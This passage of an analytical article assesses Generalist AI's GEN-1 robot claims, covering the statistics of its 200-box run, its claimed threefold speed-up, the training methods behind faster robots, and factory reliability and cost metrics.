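| 99.9% | 82% | 220 |
| 99.5% | 37% | 345 |
| 99% | 13% | 650 |
| 98% | 1.8% | 2,800 |
| 97% | 0.2% | 14,700 |
| 95% | 0.004% | 570,000 |

These are small numbers of folds for a robotics company. Generalist AI gives GEN-1's folding time as 12.1 seconds per box, not counting the time to fetch and place it. At that speed, 650 folds take a little over two hours and 2,800 take about nine and a half. A robot with a true success rate of 98% could produce the 200-box run within a few days of ordinary testing, and one with a rate of 97% could do so within a few weeks.

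If the test continued until the robot folded 200 boxes in a row, the streak could come after many failures. The average number of failures before the first such streak is p^(−200) − 1, which is about 6 at a true success rate of 99% and 56 at 98%. Someone who saw only the last 200 attempts of the 98% robot would calculate a 95% lower bound of 98.5%, which is higher than the true rate. Normally a 95% bound is too high at most one time in twenty, but a tester who keeps going until the streak appears will get the same bound from every robot, good or bad, so the bound gives no information about the robot's reliability.

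Selection could explain the difference between 98% and 99.5%, but not the difference between GEN-0 and GEN-1. At a 95% success rate, a streak of 200 would take more than half a million folds on average, or about 80 days of folding around the clock. At GEN-0's 81%, it would take about 10^19 folds. The block run is even harder to explain by selection, because at 99% a streak of 1,800 would take about seven billion attempts.

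### What a tester has to disclose

A reader can use the zero-failure bound if the tester started counting at the first attempt, had no failures, and would have published a worse result too. It doesn't matter whether the tester planned to stop at 200 or stopped there for an unrelated reason. The bound comes out too high only if the robot gets through an improbably long run from a fixed starting point, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. That 5% limit no longer holds if the tester can restart the count after a failure.

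Once there is a failure in the record, the reason for stopping matters too. Generalist's 86 shirts are an odd number to aim for, and perhaps the 87th went wrong. If the company had decided to continue until the first failure, the 86 successes would still give a bound of 96.6%. If it had planned 87 shirts and happened to fail on the last, the bound would be 94.7%, although the robot did exactly the same thing. (It may also have run out of shirts.)

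Badithela and colleagues warn that evaluators who choose when to stop after seeing results will reach false conclusions more often than their statistics imply, unless they correct for it. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one such correction, a test for comparing two robot models. The evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. The test accounts for repeated looks at the data, so the evaluator can stop early without exceeding that error rate.

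A complete log matters as much as the stopping rule, and it has to include the attempts that the tester excluded. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a cheap robot arm move a cube into a tray and back, and they recorded every attempt. They excluded two attempts that lasted under two seconds, because somebody was still moving the cube by hand. Readers can judge whether this was fair, because the paper discloses that the two-second limit was chosen after seeing those attempts and that including them would have changed one success rate from 66% to 68%.

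Discarded trials could matter more at 99%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a test method for robotic assembly in which any human interference voids the trial, and the tester resets the equipment and tries again. That is reasonable if somebody knocks the table, but if a person steps in because the robot is stuck, the voided trial is a failure. Omitting two such failures from 200 trials would raise the success rate from 99% to 100%. Generalist hasn't said how it treated such cases and hasn't published a log.

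### When attempts are not independent

The analysis so far has treated the 200 boxes as separate pieces of evidence. They probably came from the same supplier, perhaps from one batch, and the robot folded them in one place under much the same lighting. If they all came from a batch that creased well, that would have helped with every fold.

Suppose a robot folds boxes with a 99.9% success rate in half of all batches and 96% in the other half, where the card is a little stiffer. Its average is just under 98%. The chance of 200 successes in a row is 1.6% if every box comes from a different batch, but 41% if all 200 come from the same batch, since half the time the robot gets an easy batch and usually finishes. With single-batch runs, a tester using the formula would wrongly claim an average of at least 98.5% in 41% of tests, although the formula is meant to limit such errors to 5% or fewer.

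One box can also affect the next more directly, since a robot that leaves a finished box slightly out of place has less room for the next one. Telrandhe and Sharma had this kind of problem when they ran their arm in a continuous loop. The model for putting the cube in the tray succeeded when they ran it alone but failed five times out of five in the loop, because each attempt began wherever the previous one had left the arm. Returning the arm to a fixed position between attempts solved this.

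Even so, the same model did worse in continuous operation than when a person placed the cube. It succeeded in all 10 trials with hand-placed cubes, which gives a zero-failure lower bound of 74%. In continuous operation it succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts, or 60%, with a 95% interval that ends at about 72%, below that bound. The bound was valid for hand-placed cubes but not for the job the robot actually had to do. This is the best real example here of a perfect streak misleading people, though it comes from a hobby-grade arm and a very short streak.

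Their data do not suggest that failures came in clusters. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), close to the overall rate of 60%. But the researchers recognise that 13 cases are compatible with anything from about 36% to 82%, and they call their intervals "optimistic" because they treat attempts as independent. Their arm also failed about a quarter of the time, and failures that happen once in several hundred attempts may have quite different causes, such as a bad batch or a loosening screw, which would tend to persist.

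Slow changes can also affect a robot's reliability. Telrandhe and Sharma planned to mix up the order of their tests to guard against the effects of motor heating, lighting changes and wear. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* gives the example of a laboratory robot that begins to drop caps once its fingers warm up. Generalist's 200 boxes are about 40 minutes of folding, which may be too short for such a fault to appear and is certainly too short to show what happens after a month.

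*HolidayFactory 1.0* strictly treats the run as the unit of analysis, because jobs in one run share whatever state the earlier jobs left behind. Taken literally, this would reduce Generalist's box evidence to one successful run. The formula with n = 1 gives a lower bound of 5%, which is far too low for a robot that has just folded 200 boxes. A useful bound lies between 5% and 98.5%, depending on how much conditions vary between runs, which a single run can't show. For example, if the boxes came in ten batches and those in each batch succeeded or failed together, the 200 boxes would count as only ten observations, with a lower bound of 74%.

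NIST's method calls for at least 30 trials. Before each one, the tester moves the task board and parts to new random positions within the robot's reach, which makes the results more likely to be independent. The method then uses a formula from Gilliam and colleagues to turn the number of successes into a bound. (The NIST document calls this an upper bound, but the paper it cites defines it as a lower one.) Random placement wouldn't remove the effect of a single batch of card or a single afternoon's lighting, so a tester who cares about those has to vary them too. Ten runs of 20 boxes, each on a different day with a different batch, would take the same amount of folding as Generalist's one long run and would be much better evidence of how the robot performs in general.

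## Checking the threefold speed-up

Generalist bases its claim that GEN-1 is about three times faster on measurements of only two tasks, folding a box and packing a phone. These measurements are separate from the run of 200 boxes, which shows how rarely the robot needs help but not how fast it works.

According to Generalist AI, GEN-1 can fold a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0, a robot foundation model from rival company Physical Intelligence, both took roughly 34 seconds on identical boxes. A later Physical Intelligence model, π∗0.6, took about as long on a similar but not identical box. For phones, Generalist says GEN-1 took 15.5 seconds and was 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, so GEN-0 must have taken about 43 seconds.

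| Task | Model | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a box | GEN-1 | 12.1 s | Folding only |
| Folding a box | GEN-0 | About 34 s | Folding only, identical box |
| Folding a box | π0 | About 34 s | Folding only, identical box |
| Folding a box | π∗0.6 | About 34 s | Folding only, different box |
| Packing a phone | GEN-1 | 15.5 s | Start and stop points not stated |
| Packing a phone | GEN-0 | About 43 s (implied) | Start and stop points not stated |

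### From 2.8 to "roughly 3x"

GEN-1 folds the box in 12.1 seconds, down from about 34 seconds, which makes it about 2.81 times as fast. If the earlier time was between 33.5 and 34.5 seconds, the ratio is between 2.77 and 2.85. For a threefold gain, GEN-1 would need to take 11.3 seconds. Rounding 2.8 up to 3 exaggerates the gain only slightly, since GEN-1 cuts the folding time by 64% and a threefold gain would cut it by 67%.

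Extending the speed-up from two tasks to tasks in general is harder to justify. The headline claim doesn't limit the "roughly 3x" to particular tasks. A few paragraphs later the gain is "up to ~3x", and Generalist mentions only in the announcement's section on speed that there were two tasks. It gives no times for vacuums, T-shirts, blocks or auto parts. If GEN-1 sped up less on those, "roughly" would be inaccurate, though "up to" would still be correct.

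Generalist also uses "state of the art" for two different comparisons. On boxes, it compares GEN-1 with another company's models as well as its own. On phones, it compares GEN-1 only with GEN-0, so that result shows an improvement over its own previous model.

Most of the coverage kept some of the hedging. Robotics and Automation News (2026) wrote "up to three times faster", and SiliconANGLE wrote of an "almost three-times speedup". The Robot Report combined two claims when it wrote that GEN-1 was roughly three times faster than the state of the art "for demonstrations". Generalist says that GEN-1 can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from, but doesn't say by how much. Elite Robots left out the comparison and credited GEN-1 with "a 3x speed increase".

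### What the stopwatch leaves out

Generalist times box folding from when the robot touches the box to fold it until the fold is complete. It says it chose this rule to make a comparison possible, which is a good reason because the robots in the various videos do different things before and after the fold. But a factory's output depends on the whole cycle time, which includes fetching the flat card, putting the finished box somewhere and waiting for the next one.

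Suppose fetching and placing add 10 seconds to every box. The older models would then need 44 seconds per box and GEN-1 would need 22.1, so the speed-up would be 2.0 times instead of 2.8. With x extra seconds per box, the speed-up is (34 + x) / (12.1 + x), which falls towards 1 as x grows.

| Extra time per box | Older models | GEN-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 34 s | 12.1 s | 2.8 |
| 5 s | 39 s | 17.1 s | 2.3 |
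| 10 s | 44 s | 22.1 s | 2.0 |
| 20 s | 54 s | 32.1 s | 1.7 |
| 30 s | 64 s | 42.1 s | 1.5 |

These figures assume that the extra time is the same for every model. GEN-1 may well fetch and place boxes faster too. If it took 5 seconds to do this and the older models took 10, the overall speed-up would be 2.6 times. But GEN-1 can't shorten the wait for a conveyor belt or for a person to bring more card.

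Generalist could settle the question by publishing how long the 200-box run took. At 22.1 seconds per box, for example, it would have lasted about 74 minutes. A viewer could work out the duration from the video's playback speed, but the caption doesn't give it.

It is also unclear whether 12.1 seconds is GEN-1's average or its best time. Generalist writes that the model "can" assemble a box in that time and is "able to achieve" folds in about 12 seconds, which would be true of a single good fold. An average would include folds where the robot slips and has to grasp again. If folds normally took 12.1 seconds but one in ten took 8 seconds longer, the average would be 12.9 seconds.

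Generalist doesn't say whether GEN-1 was working at the claimed speed when it achieved its 99% success rate on boxes. A company can tune a robot for reliability in one test and speed in another and get genuine results in both, so a buyer needs the two figures from the same set of attempts.

### Timing rivals from their videos

Generalist links each of the older box times to a source, so anyone with a stopwatch can check them. That makes the box comparison easier to verify than the success rates. But Generalist does not say how many folds it timed for each model, or how it picked them. Fold times vary within a long video, so comparing GEN-1's best fold with a rival's typical one would exaggerate the gain. Comparing averages over, say, 50 consecutive folds from each robot would avoid this.

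Generalist filmed GEN-1 to show speed, on a task where it already knew the time to beat. Its rivals weren't competing on speed, and a company that films a robot to show its skill or endurance may run it well below its top speed.

π0 is an old opponent, too. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) dates from 31 October 2024, 17 months before GEN-1, and π∗0.6 is the more relevant rival because Physical Intelligence released it in November 2025 and trained it partly for speed. It is also the one with the different box. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* calls the box test the only one-to-one comparison with a competitor and names π0.6 as the previous record holder, but Generalist claims identical boxes only for GEN-0 and π0.

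Physical Intelligence has not published a folding time that would let us check the threefold speed-up. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer job, in which the robot takes a flat sheet from a pile, folds it into a box, sticks on a label and places the box in a crate. The sheets sometimes cling together or bend. An attempt counts as a success if the robot finishes within 600 seconds, but that limit covers the whole job, so it gives little indication of how long the fold takes.

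Hardware differences could also matter. Amin and colleagues used two six-jointed arms with simple two-fingered grippers. Generalist's announcement doesn't name the arms in its speed videos. Elite Robots, the arm manufacturer, lists "3x Trajectory Acceleration" among the highlights of the collaboration. This is supplier publicity, but it raises the possibility that GEN-0 and GEN-1 ran on different arms or with different motor controls, in which case some of the gain would come from the equipment.

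Despite these doubts, the speed-up is probably real. Three models from two companies all took about 34 seconds, and the 22-second gap between them and GEN-1 is too large to be a stopwatch error. It is unclear whether a fair average would show a speed-up of 2.8 times or something closer to 2.

As of early December 2026, no rival appears to have published a faster time for a comparable box, but one may exist, since robotics companies often post such results only as videos. Two weeks after GEN-1, Physical Intelligence released *π0.7* (2026), a single model that it says performs as well as its specialised ones. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that this includes π∗0.6's box building, which suggests that π0.7 matched the older model but not that it became much faster. When Generalist AI introduced GEN-1.5 in August, it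 gave no new times for boxes or phones.

Other tasks did get faster. According to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026), the robotics company XYZ cut the time its robot needs to fold clothes from about 50 seconds to 25. XYZ also reported a 96% success rate at the higher speed, whereas Generalist's box figures don't pair speed with a success rate.

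### Why fast movement is hard

When a robot moves slowly, its surroundings are nearly *quasi-static*, meaning objects stay where the robot puts them and momentum hardly matters. A model can then treat each camera image almost as a separate problem. Generalist lists several things that change at higher speeds.

Momentum is one difficulty in making a robot move faster. If a robot follows exactly the same path k times faster, its position at time t changes from q(t) to q(kt). Differentiating once shows that every velocity grows by a factor of k, and differentiating again shows that every acceleration grows by a factor of k². At 2.8 times the speed, accelerations and the forces needed to produce them are nearly 8 times as large. A cardboard flap that used to follow the fingers may now lag behind, bend or swing past its crease. Friction changes too, so card that used to slide smoothly through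 a gripper may catch or slip.

Moving its motors faster is only one way GEN-1 could finish a task 2.8 times faster. It could also pause less, take a shorter path or use both hands at once.

Moving faster also makes the robot's information less accurate. If a camera's shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, a hand moving at half a metre per second blurs across 5 millimetres of the scene, and one moving 2.8 times as fast blurs across 14. Delay causes larger errors. If a tenth of a second passes between the camera image and the resulting movement, the slower hand travels 5 centimetres and the faster one 14. These speeds and delays are invented, but they are plausible for a robot arm. A model that corrects its grip using an old image may correct for an error that no longer exists.

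A model that learned by imitation has an additional problem at higher speeds, because the arm usually falls further behind its commands, into positions that the slow training recordings don't cover. *SAIL* (2025), a Georgia Institute of Technology project on running imitation-trained robots faster than their demonstrations, identifies this mismatch and the physics of the robot as the two fundamental obstacles. Playing a robot's commands back faster tends to fail for both reasons.

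### Action chunks and asynchronous inference

A robot arm needs a steady supply of commands. π∗0.6 sends its arms 50 sets of joint positions a second, one every 20 milliseconds, and a model with billions of parameters may take longer than that to process its camera images. Developers therefore have the model predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future commands, each time it runs. The arm can carry out the whole chunk without further input from the model.

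In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk, stops, takes new images and waits for the next chunk. SiliconANGLE describes the gaps and stutters that such delays produce. The delays also limit the overall speed-up from moving faster. If a chunk contains one second of movement and the model needs 0.2 seconds to compute the next one, each round takes 1.2 seconds. Tripling the speed of the movement shortens the round to 0.53 seconds, which is only 2.25 times as fast, because the computing time hasn't changed.

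*Asynchronous inference* removes the wait by having the model compute the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one. But the new chunk is based on images that are out of date by the time it arrives, and it may not fit the old one. If the old chunk was taking the hand round the left side of a box and the new one goes round the right, the arm jerks at the join. One remedy is to treat the commands that the arm will carry out during the computation as fixed and make the model continue smoothly from them. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence published Real-Time Action Chunking, a system that it says preserves precision and speed even with long delays. SAIL also includes a method for keeping successive chunks consistent and another for scheduling commands around delays.

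Generalist calls its approach Harmonic Reasoning and has published very little about it. When the company introduced GEN-0, it described the approach as training a model to think and act at the same time. The fullest public description, quoted in This Week in Robotic Learning, refers to "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens". Tokens are the small units of data that such a model processes. The description suggests that sensor readings enter the model and commands leave it continuously, each at their own rate, instead of in alternating turns.

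One reason to want such a design is that a robot's sensors report at different rates. *Continuous Control and Multiscale Sensor Fusion with Neural CDEs* (McCann Ramirez, Varley and Zeng, 2022) gives the example of a robot that might receive video 30 times a second, joint positions 100 times and force readings 500 times. The usual practice is to bundle these readings into fixed time windows, and the paper proposes a more continuous alternative. Zeng later co-founded Generalist, but nothing public shows that Harmonic Reasoning uses the same mathematics.

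Later posts add only a few details. Generalist AI's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* (July 2026) treats harmonic reasoning as a part of the network between sensor processing and actuation, whose weights change during fine-tuning. The GEN-1 announcement attributes some of the speed to an "evolution" of the technique and mentions new forms of paged attention, a way of managing the memory a model uses while it runs. GEN-1.5 produces commands for 100 moments per second, twice π∗0.6's rate, but a higher command rate makes movement finer, not necessarily faster.

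Generalist has not published GEN-1's delay between seeing and acting, or a test with the new inference method switched off. GEN-0 already had Harmonic Reasoning and still needed 34 seconds per box, so the original technique wasn't enough to make a robot fast. Changes to it since November 2025 can explain at most part of the gain.

### How a robot can outpace its demonstrators

A robot that only imitates normally works at the pace of the people it imitates, which is slow if they controlled a robot remotely. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes that novices also hesitate where experienced operators don't, and the model copies those hesitations.

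The obvious remedy is to speed up the recordings, but by varying amounts, since a hand can cross an empty table much faster than it can thread a flap into a slot. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically by estimating how varied the possible actions are at each point in the recordings. It speeds up a stretch more if the actions vary a lot, because precision probably matters little there, and less if they are nearly always the same, because the task probably demands accuracy. Robots trained on the altered recordings worked up to three times faster without losing performance. Some succeeded more often, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of decisions in a shorter task.

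SAIL adjusts the robot's speed during a task, slowing it down for complicated movements. It reached up to 3.2 times the demonstration speed on real robots and up to 4 times in simulation, across 12 tasks. Like Generalist's figure, these are maximums. On one task, building a pyramid from three cups, SAIL sped the robot up by a factor of only 1.76, took 14.7 seconds and succeeded in 40% of attempts.

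A robot can also learn its pace from faster demonstrators. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* trained a model on demonstrations labelled by whether the demonstrator was slow or fast, so that it could predict how quickly a fast demonstrator would have followed a path that a slow one recorded. A robot using this method built the same three-cup pyramid in about 3.5 seconds, 4.2 times faster than SAIL, and succeeded more than twice as often. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) learns the pace from videos of people, arguing that robot recordings alone don't show how fast a task should go.

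This is close to one of Generalist's explanations. It argues that its wearable devices recorded people doing many kinds of tasks at full speed, so GEN-1 had already learned how objects behave in fast motion before it was trained on any robot data. The idea is reasonable, but faster data doesn't automatically make a faster robot. The retiming researchers also trained a model on only the fastest recordings in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. Those recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the full collection, but the robot running that model was just 1.07 times as fast as one trained on everything. Generalist has not published a comparison of models pretrained on fast and slow data.

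*Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) cites at least seven papers from 2025 and 2026 on speeding up imitation, so a gain of around three times is not implausible. However, most of these papers measure the gain against the robot's own demonstrations, while Generalist measures it against earlier models.

### Learning from experience with Recap

Generalist's remaining explanation is that its models "learn from experience to achieve these speeds". Reinforcement learning suits this because it can reward a robot for finishing sooner, even if no demonstrator worked that fast. *SpeedTuning* (2026), for example, uses a light form of it to speed up a robot already trained by imitation, without new demonstrations.

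Generalist has not published its training procedure. The best-documented one for a comparable model is Recap, which Amin and colleagues used to train π∗0.6. Physical Intelligence compares it to how a person might learn to build boxes, first through instruction, then coaching, then practice.

Physical Intelligence first pretrains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of the job in question. The robot can then do the job moderately well, at roughly the demonstrators' pace. Next it practises, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over remotely to correct a mistake.

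The labels become rewards. The robot loses 1 point at every time step, plus a large fixed penalty, C, if it fails. A successful attempt that takes 600 steps therefore scores about −600, and one that takes 400 scores about −400, so the training favors faster successes.

A score for a whole attempt doesn't show which movements were good, so the researchers train a second network, the *value function*. It looks at the camera images at any moment and predicts the score from there to the end, which for an attempt that will succeed is minus the number of steps remaining. Comparing two of its predictions shows whether the robot did better than expected in between. The *advantage* of an action is

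A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now),

where V is the value function's prediction. Suppose V is −400 at the start of a movement, so the network expects the robot to need 400 more steps. Fifty steps later, V is −320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, which means the robot gained 30 steps on the forecast, or 0.6 seconds at 50 steps a second. If it had fumbled and V were −370 instead, the advantage would have been −20.

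The main model then trains on all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with a short text label on each action. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and negative otherwise. Expert corrections always get a positive label. The model learns what better and worse movements look like. When the robot is in use, its operators always supply the positive label, so the model produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

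The researchers repeat the cycle of practice, value training and model training as often as needed. They restart from the pretrained model each time so that errors don't build up.

Recap can make a robot faster than any single demonstration because it evaluates short stretches of movement, not just whole attempts. One attempt may contain a quick grasp and a clumsy fold, while another contains a slow grasp and a good fold. Training favors the quick grasp and the good fold, and the model can combine them. Random variation in the robot's movements also produces slightly faster versions that no person demonstrated, and the positive labels preserve them. Expert corrections contribute little to this gain in speed. Amin and colleagues warn that even skilled operators can't reliably improve subtle qualities such as overall speed by taking over midway.

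With this method, the robot discovers new movements mostly by chance and close to what it already does, so it is unlikely to find a completely different way to fold a box. People also have to label the outcomes and reset the scene.

For T-shirts and shorts, each of two practice rounds used 300 attempts across four robots, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Over both rounds, successful folds per hour rose by 50%. Boxes needed more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second.

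Part of that doubling came from a higher success rate. For example, if success rose from 60% to 90%, the robot would need to be only a third faster to produce twice as many good boxes per hour. In most of the remaining failures, the robot ran out of time, so speed and success are hard to separate in this test. This may be why π∗0.6 still took about 34 seconds per fold after so much practice, by Generalist's timing.

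Learning to succeed doesn't necessarily make a robot fast. Amin and colleagues also tried an older training method, advantage-weighted regression, on the same laundry data. The robot succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly.

### The price of a second

The penalty C determines how much extra risk of failure is worth taking to save time. Under Recap's rewards, a faster style of folding scores better if it saves, on average, more steps than C times the extra chance of failure. Amin and colleagues say only that C is large. If it were 10,000 steps, a style that failed one more time in every 100 attempts would score better if it saved more than 100 steps, or two seconds, per box. With a penalty of 1,000 steps, saving more than a fifth of a second per box would be enough.

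At a 99% success rate, one more failure in 100 attempts doubles the number of failures. A small change in this setting could therefore undo much of GEN-1's gain in reliability while improving its speed figure, or the reverse. If Generalist's training involves a similar trade-off, the company has not said how it balanced speed against reliability.

Generalist AI has also not said how much practice GEN-1 needed. As of early December 2026, it listed no research post on how the model learns from experience, and the announcement mentions only theoretical work on reinforcement learning and "multimodal human guidance". The only firm clue is the hour of robot data per task. An hour of non-stop folding yields about 106 boxes at GEN-0's pace, or 298 at GEN-1's. π∗0.6 needed two rounds of 960 attempts to double its output, which would take 18 hours even at 34 seconds each. Either Generalist's method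 needs far less practice than Recap, perhaps because the model starts out better at fast movement, or the robot's practice doesn't count towards the hour.

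## Working out what a production line needs

Generalist AI describes GEN-0's success rates, which average 64%, as "not production-ready" and GEN-1's average of 99% as "production-level". The announcement gives no threshold between the two. GEN-0 reached 81% on boxes, so for that task the threshold could be anywhere between one failure in five attempts and one in a hundred. A manufacturer whose robot spoils one box in 20 can't tell whether that is good enough for production. Generalist AI later called GEN-1.5's success rates "modest", again without giving a threshold.

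A single threshold would not suit every factory. Generalist writes in the GEN-1 announcement that the definition of success is "task-specific, workflow-specific, and ultimately user-defined". The international standard for factory performance indicators, ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2014), leaves many thresholds to the individual company, which acts when an indicator crosses the level it has chosen. A carton packer, an auto-parts kitter and a phone assembler can therefore all follow the standard with very different thresholds.

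### What "production-level" could mean

The phrase could mean that GEN-1 is good enough to sell for some tasks. It could also mean, more ambitiously, that the robot does them as well as a person or a conventional machine built for the job.

A robot is good enough to sell if it leaves some customers better off than they were without it. USV's *Generalist*, a post in which the venture capital firm announces its investment in the company, calls "reliability at speed" the key metric for commercial viability and GEN-1's results "sufficient to power deployments". USV has a financial interest in that conclusion and gives no customer results. But customers do pay for robots that still need regular help. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, a company whose robots use Physical Intelligence's models to pack real online orders in American warehouses. One robot worked a full shift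 at 96.4% autonomy, and Ultra has a remote team that steps in when a robot gets stuck. Autonomy isn't a success rate, so the 96.4% can't be compared with GEN-1's 99%.

A claim that a robot matches human workers requires a comparison with a person doing the same job with the same parts, scored the same way. Generalist's announcement gives no human time or error rate for any of the six tasks. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) made such a comparison for four publicly available models, not including GEN-1. A robot arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, first under a model's control and then under a person's. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the person. The person steered the arm remotely, which is slower than working by hand, so the gap would be wider if the model were compared with a worker at a bench.

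Equal error rates wouldn't make the robot equal to a worker either. A worker who tears a carton usually notices, throws it away and picks up another within a few seconds. If GEN-1 can't do that, someone has to spend time dealing with its failure.

Generalist doesn't really claim that GEN-1 matches conventional automation on reliability. It acknowledges in the announcement that traditional systems have repeated the same motions reliably for decades, and says that GEN-1's advantage is a generality those systems can't match. That argument is stronger for servicing vacuums than for folding boxes, since factories can already buy machines that fold cartons.

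### The measures factories use

Manufacturers rarely judge a machine by its success rate alone. Positronic Robotics chose units per hour and mean time between failures for its PhAIL benchmark because, according to Robotics and Automation News, it wanted to assess robots the way businesses assess other automation.

Takt time is the pace that customer demand sets: the working time available divided by the number of items the factory has to deliver. If customers need 1,500 boxes from an eight-hour shift, the takt time is 28,800 / 1,500 = 19.2 seconds. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, which leaves about 7 seconds for fetching the card and putting the box down. If those steps take 10 seconds, each box takes 22.1 seconds and the factory needs a second robot, however reliable the first one is.

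First-pass yield is the share of items that come out right without rework. A fumbled grasp that leaves no mark on the box doesn't lower it, but a box that somebody has to refold does. ISO has separate quantities for good, reworked and scrapped items, whereas a single success rate doesn't show how many items fall into each group.

Defects per million is the failure rate on a scale suited to very reliable processes. If every GEN-1 failure is a bad box, a 99% success rate means 10,000 defects per million boxes. Some factories instead count defects per million *opportunities*, such as individual folds. If a box has ten folds and each bad box has one bad fold, the same robot produces only 1,000 defects per million opportunities. A buyer therefore has to ask which figure a supplier is quoting.

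Engineers also separate failures from assists. In an assist, an operator clears a jam and restarts the machine, whereas a failure usually means a repair. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, measures the mean time between failures and the mean time between assists separately. Most of GEN-1's failures would probably count as assists, because nothing breaks. The chip-equipment industry's reliability standard, SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability*, adds mean *cycles* between failures. A robot with a 99% success rate averages 100 cycles between failures at any speed, but its mean time between failures gets shorter as it gets faster.

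Overall equipment effectiveness, or OEE, combines availability, performance and quality in one percentage. OPC Foundation's *KPI Calculation*, part of a specification for exchanging data between machines, has these formulas, with "effectiveness" as its name for performance:

- Availability = actual production time / planned busy time
- Performance = planned time per item × items made / actual production time
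- Quality = good items / items made

Multiplying the three cancels most of the terms, leaving OEE = planned time per item × good items / planned busy time. In an example from Reliable Plant, a maintenance publication, a machine that could fill 28,800 bottles produces only 9,000 sellable ones, so its OEE is 31.25%. Reliable Plant counts breakdowns under availability and minor stops under performance. Factories may disagree about whether a two-minute robot jam is a breakdown or a minor stop, but the OEE is the same either way.

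Even one of these terms can have several meanings. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* reviews four definitions of availability for chip factories. SEMI's version distinguishes uptime that depends on the equipment from uptime that depends on its supplier. A robot contract would need similarly precise definitions, since a factory and Generalist could easily disagree about who is at fault when damp card stops the robot.

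### One eight-hour shift

Suppose a robot does nothing but fold boxes for eight hours, so that folding time is the whole cycle time. At 12.1 seconds per box, GEN-1 attempts about 2,380 boxes. With a 99% success rate, it fails on about 24 of them, or one every 20 minutes. GEN-0, at 34 seconds per box and an 81% success rate, attempts about 850 and fails on about 160, or one every three minutes. GEN-1 finishes the shift with about 2,360 good boxes to GEN-0's 690, or 3.4 times as many.

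At a given success rate, a faster robot fails more often per hour. At 99%, GEN-1 fails on average once every 100 boxes. Those boxes would take 57 minutes at GEN-0's pace, but GEN-1 works 2.8 times as fast and finishes them in 20, so the attendant has to come almost three times as often. To keep failures 57 minutes apart, GEN-1 would need a success rate of about 99.64%.

How much this matters depends on how long the robot stands still after each failure. Arkhangelskiy points out that a factory's output depends on reset, recovery and intervention time as well as on the time per item. Generalist has published none of these times. If each failure stopped the robot for two minutes, for example, GEN-1 would spend 1,210 seconds folding and 120 seconds waiting for every 100 boxes, and would lose about 9% of the shift.

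| Success rate | Folding time | Folding time between failures | Share of shift lost | Good boxes per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (GEN-0) | 34 s | 3 min | 40% | 411 |
| 99% | 34 s | 57 min | 3.4% | 810 |
| 99% (GEN-1) | 12.1 s | 20 min | 9.0% | 2,144 |
| 99.9% | 12.1 s | 3 h 22 min | 1.0% | 2,354 |
| 99.99% | 12.1 s | 33 h 37 min | 0.1% | 2,378 |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds 210 good boxes, or about 10%. Raising it to 99.99% adds only 24 more. A factory that cares only about output has little reason to pay for that last improvement. It would have more reason if it wanted to leave the robot unattended overnight, or if a bad box did serious damage later in the process.

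The share of time lost is fd / (t + fd), where f is the failure rate, d is the stoppage after each failure and t is the cycle time. Because f and d appear only as a product, halving the stoppage raises output as much as halving the failure rate, and it may be much easier. GEN-1 would lose less than 1% of the shift if it could push a bad box down a chute and carry on after 10 seconds, but a third of the shift if the attendant took ten minutes to arrive.

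If fetching and placing each box adds 10 seconds, GEN-1 attempts about 1,300 boxes in the shift, fails once every 37 minutes and loses 5% of its time. The success rate is also uncertain. The run of 200 boxes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as low as 98.5%, which would raise the number of failures in the original shift from 24 to 36.

OEE can mislead in this comparison. With two-minute stoppages and a planned time of 12.1 seconds per box, GEN-1 is available 91% of the time and 99% of its boxes are good, so its OEE is 90%. The slower robot with the same success rate scores 96% against its own planned time of 34 seconds, although it makes 810 good boxes and GEN-1 makes 2,144. Measured against 12.1 seconds, it would score 34%. Arkhangelskiy found a similar reversal among the four models he tested. ACT, a small model, ranked third on throughput relative to a person but first on the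 chance of beating the person on any one item.

### What one failure costs

Whether 24 failures a shift is tolerable depends mostly on what each one costs. Let s be the amount the robot saves on each item, before counting failures, and c the average cost of a failure. The robot saves money overall as long as its failure rate is below s / c. The table uses a saving of 5 cents an item, an attendant paid $30 an hour and a production line that loses $5,000 for each hour it stands still. The amounts are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

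| Result of a failure | Cost of one failure | Success rate needed to break even | Failure cost per item at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot discards a spoiled carton and carries on | $0.50 | 90% | 0.5 cents |
| A spoiled carton also takes two minutes of an attendant's time | $1.50 | 96.7% | 1.5 cents |
| A defective item reaches a customer, who returns it | $50 | 99.9% | 50 cents |
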